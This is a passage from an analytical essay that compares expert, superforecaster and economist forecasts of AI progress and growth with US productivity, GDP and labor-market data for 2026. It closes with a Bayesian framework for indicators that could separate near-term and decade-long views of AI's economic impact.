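None of these medians comes near explosive growth, even though AI in the rapid scenario surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Even so, growth of 3.5 percent instead of 2.5 would make the economy 25 percent bigger in 2050. The median economist also expects the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from about 62 percent to 55 percent by 2050. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of that fall to AI, equivalent to about 10 million jobs. The richest tenth of households would hold 80 percent of the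 country's wealth, up from 71 percent.

Respondents were much less sure about this scenario than the medians suggest. For the late 2040s, the median economist gave an 80 percent range of 1 to 7 percent growth, and the median AI expert gave 2.3 to 9.3 percent. A few people forecast much faster growth. The superforecaster who writes the blog Bayesian Investor gave rapid progress a 49 percent chance and forecast growth of 32 percent a year from 2030 to 2050, which would make the economy about 260 times as large.

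If an economist with the median views became certain that AI would progress rapidly, their growth forecast for the late 2020s would rise only from 2.5 to 3.3 percent. Persuading them of the near-term view would therefore take evidence about how very capable AI affects an economy, since more evidence that AI is improving quickly would not be enough.

Karger and colleagues come to a similar conclusion by separating the disagreement that comes from experts giving different odds to the three scenarios from the disagreement that comes from expecting different outcomes within the same scenario. Most of the long-run disagreement was of the second kind. Cunningham had argued the opposite, that the camps mainly disagree about how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues' method doesn't fully separate the two, though, because the scenarios describe AI only in 2030. Two people who accept the same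 scenario may still expect very different AI in 2050, and the method would count that as a disagreement about economics.

Economists most often explained their modest forecasts by noting that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also cited aging populations, trade wars and the time it takes to build power plants and data centers. Some doubted that a developed country could sustain double-digit growth, since none ever has. The survey therefore mostly shows that economists find the historical evidence for the decade view convincing, and it is not independent of that evidence.

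One of their answers is hard to reconcile with the rapid scenario. The median economist expects business and analytical jobs to keep about their present share of the labor force, 20 to 21 percent, through 2050, while blue-collar jobs fall from 13 percent to 8. Superforecasters expect the business and analytical share to fall to 16 percent. Perhaps the economists have good reasons to think demand for office work will hold up when AI is better at most of it, but some may also have struggled to take the scenario literally.

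### The 2022 tournament

FRI had found a much wider gap on growth in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, known as the XPT. For four months in 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them. One question was whether world GDP would, in any year before 2100, rise more than 15 percent above its previous record. The median superforecaster gave this a 2.75 percent chance and the median AI expert 25 percent, according to Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*

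But only five AI experts answered that question. Many of the 89 experts worked on other subjects, such as nuclear weapons or biological risks. When FRI asked again in a survey after the tournament, the median answer was 5 percent among 23 AI experts and 3 percent among 78 superforecasters. Respondents did not work in teams and were not rewarded for accuracy, so they may have thought less about their answers. Even so, little of the gap remained in this larger sample.

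During the tournament's four months of discussion, the spread of the AI experts' dates for advanced AI grew by 35 percent, while the spread of the superforecasters' dates shrank by 38 percent.

The exact percentages shouldn't be given much weight. In the later survey, the superforecasters gave 3 percent to growth above 15 percent by 2100, but 3.8 percent to "transformative AI" by 2070, which FRI had defined as the same level of growth. These answers are inconsistent, because an event can't be more likely by 2070 than by 2100. We can conclude that superforecasters in 2022 thought explosive growth very unlikely, but not that they had a reason for choosing 3 percent over 5.

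### Twenty-two people who failed to agree

In spring 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tried harder to find out why people disagree. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes how 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts worried about AI spent eight weeks on each other's arguments. The median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median worried expert 31. They discussed the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100, rather than its effect on growth.

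The skeptics' median forecast rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Many of those who changed their forecasts did not attribute the change to the arguments they had heard.

Each group could summarize the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of their disagreement. Both gave about a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields of cognitive work by 2100, but they disagreed about how soon such AI would change everything else. The worried group's median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450.

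FRI chose these people because they disagreed strongly, so they don't represent experts in general. But like the respondents in Karger's survey, they disagreed more about the consequences of capable AI than about whether it would arrive.

### Do starting beliefs explain it?

In August 2026, Asterisk Magazine suggested that technologists and economists still disagree widely because of their starting beliefs rather than their beliefs about AI. The same odds calculation that updates a base rate shows how this could happen.

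The median skeptic's 0.1 percent is odds of 1 to 999, and the worried group's 25 percent is odds of 1 to 3. Suppose both see evidence that is ten times as likely if the worried group is right as if the skeptics are. The skeptic's probability rises to 1 percent and the worried expert's to 77 percent, so the gap between them triples even though both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence.

Different starting beliefs may not fully explain the disagreement, because the two groups also disagreed about which evidence matters. FRI had participants propose questions that could be answered by 2030 and estimate how much each answer would change their minds. The worried group cared most about progress on making AI safe, while the skeptics cared most about new lethal technologies and observed cases of AI systems seeking power. FRI calculated that one of the best questions would close only about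 5 percent of the gap between the groups.

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys experts, superforecasters and the public every month. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, it asked how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards score 7, electricity 8, agriculture 9 and the rise of humans 10. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who replied both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, halving the gap between them in nine months.

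The panelists' views started much closer together than those of the 22 people in the earlier project, and a gap of 0.36 points is small. Still, nine months of AI news seems to have changed the superforecasters' views more than eight weeks of argument changed the skeptics'. Starting beliefs probably matter most for questions like growth in 2100, where there is very little evidence so far, and less for questions about what AI can do, where new results appear every month.

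### Scores on AI capabilities

By 2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. On four questions about AI, the superforecasters had given what happened an average probability of 9.7 percent and the AI experts 24.6 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups did worst on the question about the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and AI experts 8.6 percent.

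The tournament's forecasters underestimated progress in software but overestimated progress in equipment that someone had to build and pay for. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed.

Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and as individuals neither group beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than a typical person's, but it did not beat the rule either. This gives some support to extrapolating METR's time horizons, at least over a few years.

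Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organization 80,000 Hours and a member of the LEAP panel, compared more recent forecasts with events up to October 2026. The table combines his results, from *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), with LEAP's forecasts of the time horizon.

| Forecast | Forecaster | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, end of 2026 | Todd | 32 percent | 94 percent by September 2026 |
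| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | Todd | 23 percent | 53 percent by the end of 2025 |
| 80 percent time horizon, end of 2026 | LEAP experts | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| 80 percent time horizon, end of 2026 | LEAP superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
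| Annualized revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | *AI 2027* | $38 billion | about $65 billion |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters | 4 percent | 5.7 percent |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were already more optimistic than most. By Todd's account, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. The heads of AI companies slightly overestimated its speed, and what they expected in six months took between six and 18 months. Todd counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts, even though events have moved more slowly than it predicted.

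This is a self-assessment by one of the forecasters, who also chose what to include. There are fewer independent tests than rows, because a better model raises test scores, time horizons and revenue together. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may also have been too optimistic.

Forecasts for a single year look better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that in AI Digest's survey about 2025, the median forecast was close to the result for FrontierMath but too low for tests of cybersecurity and computer use.

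### Why the forecasts came out too slow

The experts' time-horizon forecasts went wrong by implying slower growth than the recent trend. When LEAP surveyed its panel in April 2026, the best 80 percent horizon was 1.5 hours. The experts forecast 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implied a doubling about every seven months. That matched METR's original estimate of the trend, but horizons had been doubling about every four months since 2024. A new Anthropic model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

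Their longer-term forecasts implied a sharp slowdown. The median expert expected the 80 percent horizon to reach eight hours in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2028. Even if the experts meant the start of 2030, the horizon would have to double only once every 18 months to get there. METR's November results imply an 80 percent horizon of roughly 10 hours, so the models may have passed eight hours within about half a year of the survey.

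Todd made a milder version of the same mistake. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last, so Todd often picked a number halfway between the fast and slow trends. Todd also misjudged how scores rise on hard tests. The same amount of progress that takes a model from 2 to 4 percent later takes it from 10 to 20 percent, not from 10 to 12.

In August, Cotra of METR scored ten predictions from January on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) and judged that AI was reaching milestones 30 to 50 percent faster than expected. AI systems had earned perfect scores at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad and finished two Pokémon games. Progress on practical errands was less dramatic. Cotra could not find a clear case of AI organizing a whole child's birthday party, and was sure that it had not yet planned a whole wedding, although people would pay for that. Cotra chose the tasks partly because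 they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI, so that estimate may overstate AI's progress on messier work.

### Thirty years early in mathematics

AI researchers made the largest error in any of these surveys. Todd reports that in December 2024, more than 1,000 of them who had published at top conferences gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. These are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize. AI solved one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of fluids, in September 2026, less than two years after the survey. Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, with Claude that November.

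Other forecasters were closer but answered somewhat different questions. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked whether AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium problem. The median expert gave a 60 percent chance by 2040, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Todd gave 7 percent by the end of 2027. The median date among 17 forecasters in Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) was December 2035, but that question requires the AI to work independently and its proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. The Riemann proof meets LEAP's condition but probably not Metaculus', because Alpöge guided the work.

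A computer can check a proof, which gives AI companies a way to train and test their models that they lack for most jobs. It would therefore be a mistake to move all of the researchers' other dates 28 years earlier. But these researchers know the technology better than almost anyone and still missed this date by so much, so their long dates for other achievements are not strong evidence that those achievements are far away.

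### When LEAP expects AGI

In its survey of April and May 2026, LEAP asked about artificial general intelligence, defined as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the human labor.

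The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If they do, the median expert expects it to happen in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. In an older survey that Karger and colleagues cite, the median forecast of 2,778 AI researchers for AI that outperforms people at all tasks was also 2047.

The median date of 2050 leaves out the 20 percent chance that AGI does not arrive this century. If it does, experts give a 25 percent chance that it arrives by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives overall chances of about 20 percent by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065. The overall chance therefore reaches 50 percent in the late 2050s, three decades after the AI Futures Project expects AI to automate AI research.

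Part of the difference comes from LEAP's strict definition. A single office job that AI can't do well would delay the date, as would panelists being slow to agree. But the panel also expected time horizons to grow far more slowly than they had been growing, and it answered before METR published its November findings. Its date for AGI is probably too late, although we can't infer from an error about software tasks how many years to subtract for every other kind of office work.

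### Too slow on AI, right about the economy

Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

Forecasters' errors get smaller as the questions get closer to the economy. Their forecasts for test scores and mathematics were off by years. They came closer on use at work, expecting AI to be used for 4 percent of tasks when the actual figure was 5.7 percent. Korinek and colleagues' 1.4 percent is a narrower measure. OpenAI and Anthropic passed the superforecasters' revenue forecast about half a year early. But $100 billion is only about a third of one percent of US GDP, and some of it comes from customers abroad, so revenue could beat every forecast without visibly affecting growth. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that its median expert expects AI to assist with 18 percent of work hours by 2030, roughly a tripling in five years.

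Experts have mostly underestimated how fast AI would progress, which weakens the common objection that 2027 is too early for extremely capable AI because experts say 2050. But people who expected the surprising progress of the past two years to bring a surge in economic growth have been wrong so far.

The correct GDP forecasts only weakly support the decade view. Predictions of little economic change over two or three years are usually right, and few believers in fast disruption had predicted a boom by 2026. Past scores also don't show whose longer-run forecasts to trust. In the 2022 tournament, FRI found no link between people's accuracy on short-run questions and their views on risks decades away.

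The economists forecast 3.3 percent growth if AI progress is rapid. This forecast separates the two views more clearly than any other, but nobody can score it until AI surpasses people at most kinds of work.

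## What the economy shows at the end of 2026

The US economy ends 2026 with ordinary productivity growth, low unemployment, very little hiring and a boom in building data centers. AI is obviously driving the boom, but its effect on productivity, unemployment and hiring is much harder to identify because interest rates, immigration and measurement error also move those figures.

### One fast quarter of productivity

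Labor productivity rose 2.1 percent between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is almost exactly the average since 1947. It is better than the roughly 1.5 percent a year between 2007 and 2019, but the improvement began too early for AI to have started it. Batten's *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell* dates the pickup to the beginning of 2023, a few weeks after ChatGPT's release, and reports growth of 2.7 percent a year from then until the third quarter of 2025. Part of that growth was a recovery from a fall in productivity during 2022. The Productivity Institute measures from the end of 2019 instead and gets 2.0 percent a year.

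Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives a much higher figure for the latest quarter alone, 3.6 percent at an annual rate. An annual rate is the growth that would result if the quarter's pace lasted a whole year, so it multiplies the quarter's growth, and any error in it, by about four. If statisticians overestimate one quarter's output by a quarter of a percent, the annual rate comes out about one percentage point too high.

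| Quarter | Productivity growth at an annual rate | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025, first estimate | 4.9 percent | 1.9 percent |
| Fourth quarter of 2025, early estimate | 2.8 percent | 2.8 percent |
| Fourth quarter of 2025, later estimate | 1.8 percent | 2.5 percent |
| Third quarter of 2026, first estimate | 3.6 percent | 2.1 percent |

Productivity growth slowed after the 4.9 percent reported in BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026), which weakens the case that it marked the start of an AI boom. Three months after that report, BLS cut its figure for the next quarter, the fourth, from 2.8 percent (Used Car News, *Productivity Jumped in Q4*) to 1.8 percent (Used Car News, *Productivity Increased in Q4*).

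BLS will probably revise its newest productivity figure upward. It published the figure when the government estimated third-quarter GDP growth at 3.4 percent, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) later raised that estimate to 4.3 percent in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). If the estimate of hours worked doesn't change, the GDP revision adds about a percentage point to the quarter's productivity growth and 0.3 points to growth over the year.

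Even a figure of 2.4 percent wouldn't be enough to tell how much AI contributed. Korinek and colleagues estimate that 1.4 percent of work involves AI. If AI makes people 35 percent more productive in that work, output per hour is about 0.5 percent higher than it would be without AI. Spread over the four years since ChatGPT appeared, that is a little over 0.1 percentage points a year, much smaller than an ordinary revision to the data.

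Weak hiring is the more common explanation for the good productivity numbers. In Marketplace's *Labor productivity should show growth this week* (2026), Matthew Martin of Oxford Economics says the labor force is growing slowly, so growth in total hours has slowed while output keeps rising. Firms that stop hiring beginners also end up with more experienced staff, which can raise output per hour for a while without new technology. AI may be one reason they aren't hiring, but productivity would look the same if they were worried about interest rates instead.

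TFP would be a better measure, because it leaves out the effect of extra capital. Suppose labor productivity grows 2.1 percent, capital per hour grows 2 percent, and capital earns 40 percent of income. The extra capital then accounts for 0.8 points, which leaves at most 1.3 for TFP. But TFP figures come out late. BLS's *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries News Release* covers 2025, so it doesn't reflect anything firms did in 2026. TFP also rises and falls with how hard firms run their existing machines.

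### Growth from building AI

GDP growth of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026 was fast, but the quarters before it were slow. A chart in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) puts growth at 0.2 percent in the last quarter of 2025, and BEA gives 2.2 percent for the second quarter of 2026. The economist James Hamilton notes in *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (Econbrowser, 2026) that even the first estimate for the third quarter, 3.4 percent, was higher than growth in any of the previous three quarters. Growth over the four quarters was therefore no more than about 2.5 percent, below the average of 3.1 percent since 1947.

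AI's clearest effect on GDP comes from investment in building it. Business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7 percent in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020, according to the first estimate, and investment in computers and related equipment grew at 37.4 percent (Rainey, 2026, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*). Goldman Sachs calculates that AI hardware investment is now $697 billion a year above its 2022 level, or 2.1 percent of GDP (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*).

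This investment added less than 2.1 percent to GDP because some of it went on imports. When an American company imports $100 million of chips, investment rises by $100 million, but statisticians subtract the same amount as imports, so GDP doesn't change. Hamilton judged the net contribution "more modest" for this reason. If half of the $697 billion went on imports, building AI would have added about 1 percent to GDP over nearly four years, or less than 0.3 points a year. The 5.8 percent growth in private domestic demand that BEA reports for the third quarter can overstate GDP growth for the same reason, since it includes imports bought by American firms and households.

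Investment also adds to growth only while it is rising. If companies spend the same amount on AI hardware in 2027 as in 2026, that spending will add nothing to growth in 2027. Some of the boom may also replace other building. Housing investment fell at a 3.3 percent rate in the third quarter. Rainey says data centers are squeezing out home construction, while Wiseman (2026), in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, blames high mortgage rates. Both can be true if heavy borrowing for data centers helps keep interest rates high.

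### Growth from using AI

AI companies' revenue is a rough guide to how much people use their products. OpenAI and Anthropic's annualized revenue had reached $100 billion by July, which is about 0.3 percent of GDP and only a seventh of the rise in hardware investment.

Revenue can overstate or understate AI's effect on the economy. If a law firm pays $1 million for AI, the AI company's sales and the law firm's costs both rise, and GDP rises only if the law firm's work becomes worth more. But customers may gain far more than they pay. The $100 billion also leaves out what companies such as Google and Microsoft earn by putting AI into their own products.

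Still, the gap is serious for investors. If chips and servers last five years, replacing one year's extra hardware costs about $140 billion a year. If companies buy at that pace for five years, the cost rises to $697 billion a year. AI revenue would have to grow about sevenfold from the two companies' July level to cover it, unless the hardware earns money in other ways, such as by improving advertising. Someone with the near-term view can read the spending as a sign that well-informed companies expect very heavy use soon. But investors in the late 1990s were right about the internet and still laid far more cable than anyone needed for years.

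### Labor's share of income

Workers' share of income was 53.8 percent in the fourth quarter of 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (BLS 2026). It probably fell again in the third quarter of 2026, because labor costs per unit of output fell at an annual rate of 0.7 percent while prices rose. BLS measures the share differently from the model behind Anthropic's scenarios, in which it starts at 60 percent.

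Economists would expect the share to fall if AI did work that people used to do. But most of the fall since 2000 came before ChatGPT, so something else must have caused that part. Inflation is another reason for the recent decline. Hourly wages rose 3 percent over the year to November 2026, while prices rose 3.7 percent (Rainey 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). The fighting with Iran made energy prices jump this year, and wages usually take time to catch up after that happens.

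### Low unemployment and very little hiring

Unemployment fell to 4.0 percent in November, mainly because people left the labor force, which shrank by 178,000 that month and by a million over the year. BLS counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for work. If those million people had kept looking for work and not found it, the rate would have been about 4.6 percent. Many of them probably retired or left the country for reasons unrelated to AI.

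Employers shed 6,000 jobs in November, when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the slowdown with high interest rates and inflation. The economists it quotes disagreed about the report. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called it "awesomely strong" because nearly everyone who wants a job has one, while Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union called it "shockingly weak."

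Both had a point, because few people are losing jobs and few are finding new ones. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in September employers laid off 1 percent of workers and hired the equivalent of 3.4 percent. In early November, the four-week average of new claims for unemployment benefits was the lowest on record. But according to Marketplace, the hiring rate is about the same as in 2012 and 2013, when unemployment was between 7 and 8 percent. If AI is reducing the demand for workers, the effect is more likely to show in hiring than in layoffs, because leaving a job unfilled is easier than firing someone.

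### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 corporate layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, an average of about 5,000 a month. Layoffs of all kinds totaled 1.6 million in September, about 320 times that average.

The count of job cuts attributed to AI is a poor measure of what AI is doing. It depends on what companies choose to announce, and the announcements change much faster than the technology does. According to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, employers cited AI for a record 38,579 planned cuts in May 2026, about 40 percent of that month's total. In October they cited it for 1,265, a drop of 97 percent from May. A company that hired too many people may cite AI because it would rather tell investors that it is becoming more efficient. One that has replaced staff with AI may keep quiet to avoid a scandal.

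The number also leaves out jobs that companies never advertised and teams that shrank as people left. Goldman's own model, which is meant to include such effects, put AI's net drag at about 11,000 jobs a month in June. "Because of AI" can also mean that a company cut staff to pay for AI. Andy Challenger suggested this in April when he said that the money for those roles was going to AI even where AI wasn't doing the work.

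Goldman also estimates that construction work tied to data centers employs 319,000 more people than its normal trend. Subtracting the layoffs from this figure would not give a valid net gain, because the layoff count comes from company announcements and the construction figure from a comparison with a trend. The construction jobs also end when the buildings are finished.

Payroll data avoid some of these problems because they count jobs regardless of the reasons companies give for cutting them. Goldman finds that AI is holding back employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some tech jobs. Lichtenberg reports that, outside manufacturing, industries that use more AI also tend to have slower job growth. But those industries differ from the rest in many other ways, so the pattern doesn't prove that AI is the cause.

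In August, Goldman described AI's effects on hiring as "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers" (Wilkins, 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*). By late October, a Goldman memo warned that the effects had spread beyond the tech sector to finance, telecommunications and administrative services.

### The dispute over young workers

The main dispute is about young people in occupations where AI can do some of the work. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen began it in August 2025 with "Canaries in the Coal Mine?", a study of monthly ADP payroll records covering millions of American workers. Between late 2022 and July 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell 6 percent in the occupations where AI could affect the largest share of the work, while employment of older workers in those occupations rose 6 to 9 percent.

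They also compared young workers in more and less exposed jobs at the same firm, to rule out a bad year for the whole company as the cause. Employment in the more exposed jobs had fallen 13 percent relative to the others. The declines were concentrated in jobs where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them. Pay hardly changed. *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the gap had grown to about 19 percent by August 2026.

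The relative gap in employment between exposed and unexposed occupations can be large even when few or no jobs are lost. Suppose each group employs 100 young people, and ten of those in exposed occupations choose unexposed ones instead. Exposed occupations then employ 90 and unexposed ones 110, which is 18 percent fewer in the exposed group, although everyone still has work.

Critics also offer other causes, including high interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. Job advertisements for software developers began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. A tax change that year also made it more expensive to employ people to write software. These causes probably explain part of the early decline, but they have become less convincing. Congress reversed the tax change for domestic research in July 2025, and the Federal Reserve cut rates by 1.75 points between September 2024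 and December 2025, yet the gap kept growing.

Other researchers who studied larger groups of workers have found little effect. The Budget Lab at Yale and the Brookings Institution examined the mix of occupations across the US workforce in 2025. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked a survey about chatbots to official Danish records of pay and hours. McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, compared unemployment among American workers in July 2026.

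| Study | Comparison | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen | Young workers in more and less exposed jobs at the same firm | Employment gap of 13 percent, later about 19 | Other causes, and moves between occupations |
| Yale and Brookings | Change in the mix of occupations since late 2022 and in earlier periods of new technology | Only slightly faster than when the internet spread | Can miss losses in a small group |
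| Humlum and Vestergaard | 25,000 Danish workers, users and non-users of chatbots | No effect on pay or hours above 1 percent | Data end in 2024, before capable agents |
| McCrory | Workers whose tasks people automate with Claude, and other workers | No relative rise in unemployment | Misses people who stop looking for work |

These results conflict less than they seem to. Suppose 3 million people aged 22 to 25 would normally work in the most exposed occupations. Even if AI caused the whole 19 percent gap and every missing job was a real loss, the total would be 570,000 jobs. If half of the people affected found other work, the US unemployment rate would be less than 0.2 percentage points higher. A study of the entire workforce could easily miss an effect that small, but the payroll data are well suited to detecting it. There is therefore fairly strong evidence that young workers in exposed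 jobs are doing worse, but weaker evidence that AI is the main reason. There is also strong evidence that AI has not yet displaced a large share of all workers.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that Goldman found the most harm among workers aged 35 and older, whose job searches take about five weeks longer. This is compatible with the payroll study, because Goldman looked at people who had lost a job, while the payroll study mostly captures people whom nobody hired. It suggests that a study of young workers alone would miss part of the damage.

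### McCrory's assessment

McCrory's July 2026 essay summarized 18 months of Anthropic's economic research and found no significant effect of AI on the US labor market so far. Lichtenberg (2026) gives the reasons for this finding in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*. Unemployment in June was 4.2 percent, there was about one job opening for every unemployed person, and the share of prime-working-age people with a job was close to its highest in decades. Workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude had not become more likely to be unemployed than other workers.

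McCrory attributes this to AI's "stubbornly jagged" abilities, meaning it does some tasks very well and fails at others that seem no harder. The government's catalog of occupations lists no job in which Claude handles every task. People who know their field also get better results from Claude and recover more easily from its mistakes, so expertise still has value. McCrory did not expect AI to noticeably raise unemployment by the summer of 2027.

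Anthropic's interest in playing down job losses is unlikely to explain the finding, since its chief executive has spent more than a year warning about them. The choice of measure matters more, because the unemployment rate doesn't rise when a graduate who can't find a first job goes back to university or ends up waiting tables. In March 2026, McCrory and a colleague, Maxim Massenkoff, had found that young people were about 14 percent less likely than in 2022 to start a job in an exposed occupation, though the result was barely statistically significant.

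### What each view predicted for 2026

Very few people with the near-term view had predicted a transformed economy by now. Amodei's forecast of high unemployment runs to 2030, and the AI Futures Project doesn't expect AI to automate AI research until 2027. If the decade view is right, 2026 should also be quiet. Suppose a quiet 2026 had a 95 percent chance if the decade view is right and an 85 percent chance if the near-term view is right. Someone who gave the near-term view a 33 percent chance before seeing the data should then lower it to 31 percent.

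Goldman's economists recall that the year began with fears of a wave of AI layoffs. No such wave came, so that version of the near-term view failed. The political writer Richard Hanania argued in November that AI looks increasingly like a normal technology, partly because managers keep people for reasons unrelated to output, such as having someone to share the blame. Those reasons may explain why firms with steady profits haven't cut staff, but they would protect fewer jobs if profits fell.

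Past automation suggests that AI's effect on jobs will show most clearly in a recession. According to *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Joseph Briggs of Goldman found that the share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, stayed stable while the economy grew but dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020. In 25 occupations that earlier technologies disrupted, employment fell an extra 4 percent over five years for each percentage-point rise in national unemployment. Low layoffs in a growing economy are therefore weak evidence about how many jobs AI can already replace.

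Goldman expects hiring and layoffs both to stay low for one more year before AI displaces more people. That would put the change in 2028, just early enough for the two-year version of the near-term view. But Briggs estimates that AI will displace up to 9 percent of workers, about 15 million people, over roughly a decade. Spread evenly, that is 1.5 million a year, slightly fewer than American employers lay off in an ordinary month.

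## Measurements and bets that would separate the two views

An indicator can separate the near-term view from the decade view only if a particular result by a stated date is clearly more likely under one than the other. The quiet economy of 2026 was a poor test because people on both sides had expected it. Productivity growth over the next two years is a better test.

### How an observation changes the odds

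Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of labor productivity growing more than 4 percent over four quarters by the end of 2027 is 50 percent under the near-term view and 5 percent under the decade view. If it happens, the odds that the near-term view is right rise by a factor of 10 (50/5), but if it doesn't, they only fall by about half (50/95).

| Belief in the near-term view beforehand | If growth exceeds 4 percent | If it doesn't |
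|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 53 percent | 6 percent |
| 33 percent | 83 percent | 21 percent |
| 50 percent | 91 percent | 34 percent |

Someone who starts with 33 percent confidence in the near-term view should expect only a 20 percent chance of such growth (a third of 50 plus two thirds of 5). The most likely result is therefore another ordinary year, which would lower their confidence modestly, to 21 percent. An ordinary 2028 would matter more, because the two-year deadline falls at the end of that year. If the near-term view implies an 80 percent chance of fast growth by then, a second miss would multiply the odds by 20/95 and lower the same person's confidence to about 5 percent.

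Productivity often jumps after a recession because output recovers before firms start hiring again, so a jump then is weaker evidence for the two-year view. If a recession raised the decade view's probability of 4 percent growth from 5 to 20 percent, seeing that growth would multiply the odds in favor of the two-year view by 2.5 instead of 10. Multiplying the odds separately for productivity, profits and labor's share of income would also be wrong, since one boom would move all three.

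### What each view expects

In the table below, P marks a published figure and I marks an inference. Most of the published figures for 2030 come from Anthropic's economic scenarios. The table uses the extreme scenario for the near-term view and the modest one for the decade view. Korinek and colleagues did not match their scenarios to the two views, so that match is also an inference.

| Indicator | Near-term view, end of 2027 | Near-term view, 2030 | Decade view, end of 2027 | Decade view, 2030 |
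|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth over a year | above 4 percent (I) | GDP growth of 15 percent (P) | 1.5 to 2.5 percent (I) | GDP growth of 2.4 percent (P) |
| Unemployment in exposed occupations | up at least 2 points (I) | 10 to 20 percent among all workers (P) | no clear rise (I) | 3.9 percent among all workers (P) |
| Labor's share of income, starting from 60 percent | below 58 percent (I) | 45 percent (P) | above 59 percent (I) | 59 percent (P) |
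| AI in regulated sectors | some hospitals and insurers let AI make routine decisions alone (I) | most do (I) | AI advises and a person decides (I) | mostly the same, since full adoption takes decades (P) |
| Office pay relative to other pay | down 3 percent or more (I) | down about a third (P) | little change (I) | little change (I) |
| Research output per researcher | stops falling (I) | rises quickly (I) | down 5 percent (I) | down 15 percent (I) |
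| AI revenue as a share of GDP | above 1.5 percent (I) | 8 to 39 percent for a broadly defined AI sector (P) | 0.5 to 1.5 percent (I) | 1 to 3 percent (I) |

Every 2027 entry for the near-term view is inferred, because the people who hold it mostly publish dates for AI capabilities rather than economic figures. This weakens their case, because without such figures they could describe almost any economy in December 2027 as the start of the disruption they predicted.

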